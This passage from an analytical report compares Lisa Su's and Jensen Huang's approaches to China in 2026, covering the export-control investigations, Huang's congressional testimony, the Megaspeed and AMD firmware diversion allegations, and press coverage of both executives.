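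Su said in May that China accounted for about 20% of AMD's revenue. If that share held in the third quarter, AMD's revenue from China was about $2.7 billion. AMD therefore depended more on China than Nvidia did, although Nvidia took in about four times as much money from Chinese customers.

### Two visits in May

Both executives went to China in May 2026. Huang was in Beijing around the time of the meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping on 14 and 15 May. He drew crowds in the city centre, posed for photographs and ate noodles with soybean paste. Su arrived just after he left and kept a much lower profile. She spoke to software developers at an AMD event in Shanghai on 19 May and met customers and partners.

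Su also had a publicly announced meeting with Vice Premier He Lifeng, who said that Beijing welcomed companies such as AMD to "seize the opportunities presented by China’s development". Baptista and Mo of Reuters noted that Huang had no meeting at a comparable level, although he had argued more loudly than Su that American controls would hand the market to Huawei. An adviser to multinational executives, who asked for anonymity, told them that Su's quieter manner suited the political climate better.

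The adviser's explanation may be right, but the two visits are not enough to prove it. Huang came during a summit, when Chinese leaders had other visitors. Nvidia was also the company whose data-centre chips Beijing most wanted its own industry to replace, and a vice premier's public welcome would have sent Chinese buyers a confusing signal. AMD sold a range of products that Beijing had less reason to discourage, so He Lifeng could welcome Su without weakening the campaign for domestic accelerators.

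On her quiet trip to Shanghai, Su promoted ROCm, AMD's rival to Nvidia's CUDA programming platform. Many Chinese AI firms could not easily get Nvidia's best hardware at the time, and AMD hoped to gain from the contest for developers that Huang had been warning about. "We’ll continue to partner very closely with our Chinese customers," Su said, citing the size of the market and AMD's range of products.

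Huang also kept arguing in public. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In June he told shareholders that Nvidia would put American national security ahead of sales and that data centres built on smuggled chips were unworkable, according to Stan's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026). The two statements are compatible if one accepts his view that licensed sales to China serve the national interest, which his critics reject.

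### Personality in the press

Robison's 2022 account of Su described how the engineer rescued AMD from near-bankruptcy, and *Time* named her its chief executive of the year for 2024 after the same turnaround. Stephen Witt's 2023 profile of Huang in *The New Yorker* described a founder who kept telling his staff that Nvidia was thirty days from going out of business.

Reuters compared Lisa Su's and Jensen Huang's May visits in a story that Malay Mail introduced with a summary saying the two "approach China market differently". The story opened with the crowds and the noodles and mentioned that the two are distant relatives, but it also compared their companies' products. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said AMD can sell Chinese customers CPUs, gaming graphics processors and programmable chips as well as accelerators, while Nvidia depends mainly on accelerators. That gives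 AMD a way into more kinds of computer system as AI spreads through ordinary businesses.

Temperament probably explains why Su avoids quarrels with officials in either capital and why Huang will argue with a reporter about policy, but it explains sales poorly. Huang was already attacking American export controls in 2023, when Nvidia had a far larger share of the Chinese market than it has now, and his manner did not stop customers from buying. American rules, and then Chinese ones, did much more to cut Nvidia's share. AMD faces the same American limits on its best accelerators despite Su's tact.

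Su and Huang also have different business incentives. Much of AMD's Chinese revenue comes from products that neither government seriously restricts, so a public fight over accelerators could put its larger trade in those products at risk. Nvidia's accelerators are its main business and the main target of the controls, so Huang has more to gain from changing the rules. An executive with Su's temperament might have found it hard to stay as quiet in Huang's position.

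AMD had less opportunity in China than Su's reception suggested. A person familiar with its Chinese business told Baptista and Mo that AMD had sold a significant number of AI chips to Alibaba in 2025. Alibaba's engineers then had to do substantial work to debug and adapt them, because AMD's software was weaker than Nvidia's.

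## The investigations of November and December 2026

Until mid-November 2026, the dispute was over what American companies should sell to China. Investigators then began examining both companies to find out whether restricted technology had reached forbidden buyers there.

### Huang's resignation and return

Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of extramarital affairs, one of them with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore chip buyer Megaspeed, whom some US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence, though no agency has officially found that she was a spy and he denies giving her confidential information.

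Huang's resignation wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off Nvidia's market value, according to Wright (2026) in *What Does Nvidia Have to Say About Jensen Huang?* Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive, and the board said it had no plan to bring Huang back (권, 2026, *리사 수 AMD CEO, '오촌당숙' 젠슨 황 스캔들에 "소음 가라앉을 것"*). On 17 November, Huang said in his first statement since leaving that he was open to returning (Combs and Fitzgerald, 2026, *Jensen Huang open to Nvidia return in first statement since resignation*).

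The board reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned. *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) reports that President Trump had intervened on his behalf, which drew criticism from both parties. Huang told senators that Trump had called him twice during his absence and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials give the board assurances about his return (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The same administration licenses Nvidia's exports and is conducting a criminal investigation that involves one of Nvidia's customers. Its support for Huang is therefore weak evidence of whether the allegations are true.

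On 1 December two House committees questioned Huang behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours, and the next day they questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. On 3 December Huang testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee at a hearing on the oversight of export controls.

### Megaspeed and the question of diversion

Nvidia could sell many chips to a company in Singapore that it could not sell to one in China. Some of the chips Megaspeed bought allegedly went on to China, which Megaspeed denies. The Justice Department is investigating possible export-control violations involving the company, and the Commerce Department has put seven firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, including three with Megaspeed in their names. The listings do not prove that the firms broke the law, because officials can list a firm when they have reasonable cause to believe it threatens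 national security, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee, also cited reports of a second route, in which Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In that case the chips never enter China, so better hardware tracking would not stop the practice.

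Nvidia's defence depends on what it knew about its customers. Huang said in his written statement that he believed the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting or would divert them to China. He promised to keep investigating Megaspeed and to cooperate with government inquiries.

The export regulations define knowledge to include awareness that a fact is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate effort to avoid finding out. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used similar language when he accused Huang of "willful blindness". Mast said the answers he heard most often on 1 December were "I do not recall" and "I don't know". Nvidia's liability may depend on whether it ignored warning signs, which Huang's statements about his own beliefs do not settle.

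### Nvidia's new compliance measures

Nvidia announced the first measure while Huang was out of office. Its board set up a committee on national security and export controls on 17 November, and the company's existing trade compliance team will report to it, according to *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation* (Bonifacic, 2026).

On 30 November, the day before the House interview, Nvidia announced a broader programme. It said it would expand the use of Fleet Intelligence, a tool it introduced in 2025 that helps detect smuggled chips, and have its chief security officer report directly to Huang. It has also created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. The effectiveness of Fleet Intelligence depends on whether smugglers can switch it off.

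Nvidia also declared its support for limits set by Congress, which was considering tighter chip controls and might include some in the year-end defence bill. The Star's *Jensen Huang’s departure may signal tighter US controls on AI chip exports* (2026) had connected Huang's exit with that debate two weeks earlier. Nvidia's declaration was a concession for a company whose chief executive had called the controls a failure in 2025. But accepting whatever limits Congress sets is different from arguing for strict ones, and Nvidia can still lobby over how strict they should be.

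### Huang's statements before and after

CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* recalled that Huang had once said he was certain that nobody was smuggling or diverting Nvidia's chips to China and that China was not using American chips to train its weapons. His position also changed between Tuesday and Thursday of the same week. Hanson compared his opening statement to the House with his written statement for the Senate.

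| Subject | Before December 2026 | House, 1 December | Senate, 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | sure that it was not happening | Nvidia had not sold to customers it believed were diverting chips | the same, but "no company alone can stop smuggling" |
| Megaspeed | – | it "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge" | "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China" |
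| Nvidia's own compliance | Nvidia follows the rules Washington sets | he believed it had complied with all applicable laws | its responsibility is "to comply fully"; no written assurance about the past |
| Effect of the controls | a failure that strengthened Chinese rivals | they could give Huawei a protected home market | export compliance is "essential to protecting national security"; no warning about Huawei |
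| The world's AI | should run on American technology | should run on American technology | should run on American technology |

Huang changed his position most clearly on smuggling. In June he had told shareholders that data centres built on smuggled chips were unworkable, but he told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled." Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had already admitted under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had gone to China.

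The concession weakens Huang's claim that the controls mainly push customers towards Chinese suppliers, because buyers would have less reason to break the law to get Nvidia's chips if Huawei's were nearly as good. But smuggling also means that the controls keep out fewer chips than their defenders would like. How much this helps either side depends on how many chips were smuggled, and Huang did not give a number.

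Huang's Senate wording on Megaspeed is narrower. Hanson pointed out that proof of diversion would not necessarily contradict a statement about what Huang had believed. Mast also noticed the change. Huang attributed his caution to recent media reports that raised further questions about the company. His explanation is reasonable, although many of those questions were already public when he made the firmer statement on Tuesday.

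Huang still maintained at the hearing that Nvidia had complied with export controls, Mollman and Feldman reported, so the missing assurance about the company's past conduct is less significant than it appears.

When Huang said that export compliance is essential to national security, he was talking about obeying the rules, which a company can do even if it considers them a mistake. He did not say the controls were well designed, or withdraw his view that they had failed. He had warned the House about Huawei only two days earlier, so he probably left the warning out of the Senate statement because of the audience, not because he had stopped believing it.

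Huang told the Senate that the world's AI infrastructure should use American technology, and that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. This policy would still allow Nvidia to sell China older chips under licence, which is roughly how the government has treated the H200. The change in his policy position was therefore one of emphasis, but he also changed his factual account of smuggling.

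Huang went further in the Senate statement, writing that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics." This is hard to accept at face value, because he had argued since 2023 that export controls would cost the United States its lead over China. It is more believable as a narrower admission that he had underestimated how China might obtain restricted technology, a reading that the next sentence of the statement supports.

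### The senators' response

Few of the senators who challenged Huang accepted that he had been naive. Katie Britt, a Republican, suggested that his mistakes came from arrogance. Pete Ricketts, another Republican, questioned his credibility and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said he had "repeatedly lied to the American people" and to investors to justify selling chips to China. Huang answered, "I made statements that were truthful," as quoted in *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* (Bell, 2026).

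To show that Huang lied, his critics would need evidence that he knew about the smuggling when he denied it. The interview with Teter, the lawyer, may matter here, because Mast said that Teter's account did not match Huang's and that he believed Teter more. Scott demanded that Nvidia preserve all its documents on the matter. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, so part of its inquiry concerns the department that issues the licences.

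### The allegations about AMD

AMD faced its own diversion dispute before Huang resigned. In September a semiconductor analyst said AMD should be investigated for "treason" because restricted AMD chips were on offer in China. *Leading semiconductor analyst says AMD should be investigated for 'treason'* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the parts were RFSoCs, programmable chips that process radio signals directly and can be used in radar. A chip worth $36,000 had allegedly been quoted at $1,000 for a crowdfunding project. AMD said the chips had been diverted.

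The price fits AMD's explanation better than the analyst's accusation, since a company has little reason to sell a scarce product at a thirty-sixth of its value. A price that low is more likely for stolen, salvaged or fake parts, or for an offer the seller could not honour. This does not show that AMD monitored its distributors well enough.

The second allegation came on 19 November from Hunterbrook Media, a news outlet with an affiliated investment fund. It concerned IEIT Systems, a Chinese server maker that the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in March 2025. Hunterbrook examined an update that IEIT published on 19 October 2026 for a server with AMD processors. The update contained AMD firmware, the code that starts up a processor. At least six newer versions of AMD's firmware had appeared in IEIT's updates since the listing, and the latest included code that AMD released after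 the restrictions took effect, according to China Money Network's *AMD Shares Slide as China Firmware Allegations Put Lisa Su Under Scrutiny* (2026).

Hunterbrook also found firmware that was 99.94% identical at Maginfra in China, Kaytus in Singapore and Aivres Systems in California. Kaytus's audited accounts list IEIT as its ultimate holding company. Aivres was once an IEIT subsidiary. A later lawsuit over its ownership ended in a settlement, without a ruling.

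The files are good evidence that IEIT kept getting new AMD code, but they do not show who supplied it. The supplier might have been AMD, a distributor or a software partner, and may have had a licence. AMD said the report "misrepresents AMD's business practices and relationships". Hunterbrook's affiliated fund had bet against AMD's shares, which is a reason to check Hunterbrook's work. Others can do so because IEIT published the update. The shares fell by as much as 11% that day, less than they had lost on 5 November.

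The allegation is awkward for AMD because it involves ordinary server processors, which AMD can sell to most Chinese customers but may need a licence to supply to IEIT. AMD billed customers in China and Hong Kong about $7.75 billion in 2025, or 22.4% of its revenue, so it has many buyers and intermediaries to check.

Hours later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released its records of the AI chips licensed for China. Hunterbrook Media's *Congress Releases Confidential Files Detailing Requests by AMD and Nvidia* (2026) counted eight AMD applications, each for 75,000 MI325X accelerators. Officials had approved four by 11 May, for a subsidiary of ByteDance, a subsidiary of Tencent, the video company Kuaishou and the ride-hailing company DiDi.

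| As of 11 May 2026 | AMD | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips requested for China | 600,000 | about 2.84 million |
| Chips approved | 300,000 | about 580,000 |
| Share of request approved | 50% | 20% |

Su had complained about the controls much less than Huang, but AMD applied for access to the same market, and officials approved a larger share of its requests than of Nvidia's. Eight applications are too few to show that officials preferred AMD.

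AMD told the Commerce Department in every application that the risk of diversion was "low". In its summary, the committee named eight companies that might install Nvidia's chips, including Maginfra and Aivres. It said some of the eight were also listed as final recipients on AMD applications, but did not specify which. The committee did not accuse either chipmaker of specific wrongdoing, and AMD said it had complied with the law.

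### Su on Nvidia's troubles

Su spoke about Huang's departure at the TomorrowX summit in Austin, Texas, on 17 November, two days before the Hunterbrook report. She called Nvidia an amazing company and Huang an outstanding leader, and said that AMD and the industry needed to keep some distance from the "noise", which would die down with time. She did not comment on the allegations against him or on whether AMD would benefit, according to IT之家's *这是AMD的巨大机遇* (2026). She talked instead about AMD's opportunities in AI infrastructure, and repeated that demand exceeded supply (林, *蘇姿丰發聲挺黃仁勳*, 2026).

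No public comment by Su on the firmware report or the September dispute has turned up.

### Character and compliance in the coverage

Reporters covering Nvidia's troubles focused on Huang as well as the company. Wright called him a "disgraced ex-CEO" and wrote that people online had talked about little else since he resigned. 林 described Alice Huang as a Chinese spy, though no US agency has officially established this. 권's headline about Su's cautious remarks identified Huang as her relative.

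Other reporters focused on compliance. Hanson's comparison mainly covered Megaspeed, smuggling and Nvidia's legal duties, and CBS News checked Huang's earlier claims about China. Scott made the same distinction at the hearing, telling Huang that the committee's business was national security, not his moral failings.

The two subjects overlap. Lawmakers said Jensen Huang had acknowledged leaving his phones and computers with Alice Huang, which is a security matter whatever their relationship was. He told them he had no indication that anyone had tampered with the devices or taken anything from them. Democratic senator Ruben Gallego raised the possibility of influence as well as theft, since Jensen Huang had been seeing her while he lobbied Congress (Decoding Fox News (2026), in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking*).

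Coverage of AMD was almost entirely about firmware, corporate ownership and the share price. China Money Network's headline put Su "under scrutiny", but the article reported nothing she had personally done. Some of the difference from the coverage of Huang was justified, because he faced questions about his own conduct and had testified under oath, while the AMD report did not identify who had supplied the code. Coverage of the licensing records allows a fairer comparison, because the records included both companies on the same terms. AMD accounted for 34% of the approved chips, but Hunterbrook, which had a financial interest in drawing attention to AMD, noted that The New York Times had focused largely on Nvidia's applications when it broke the story.
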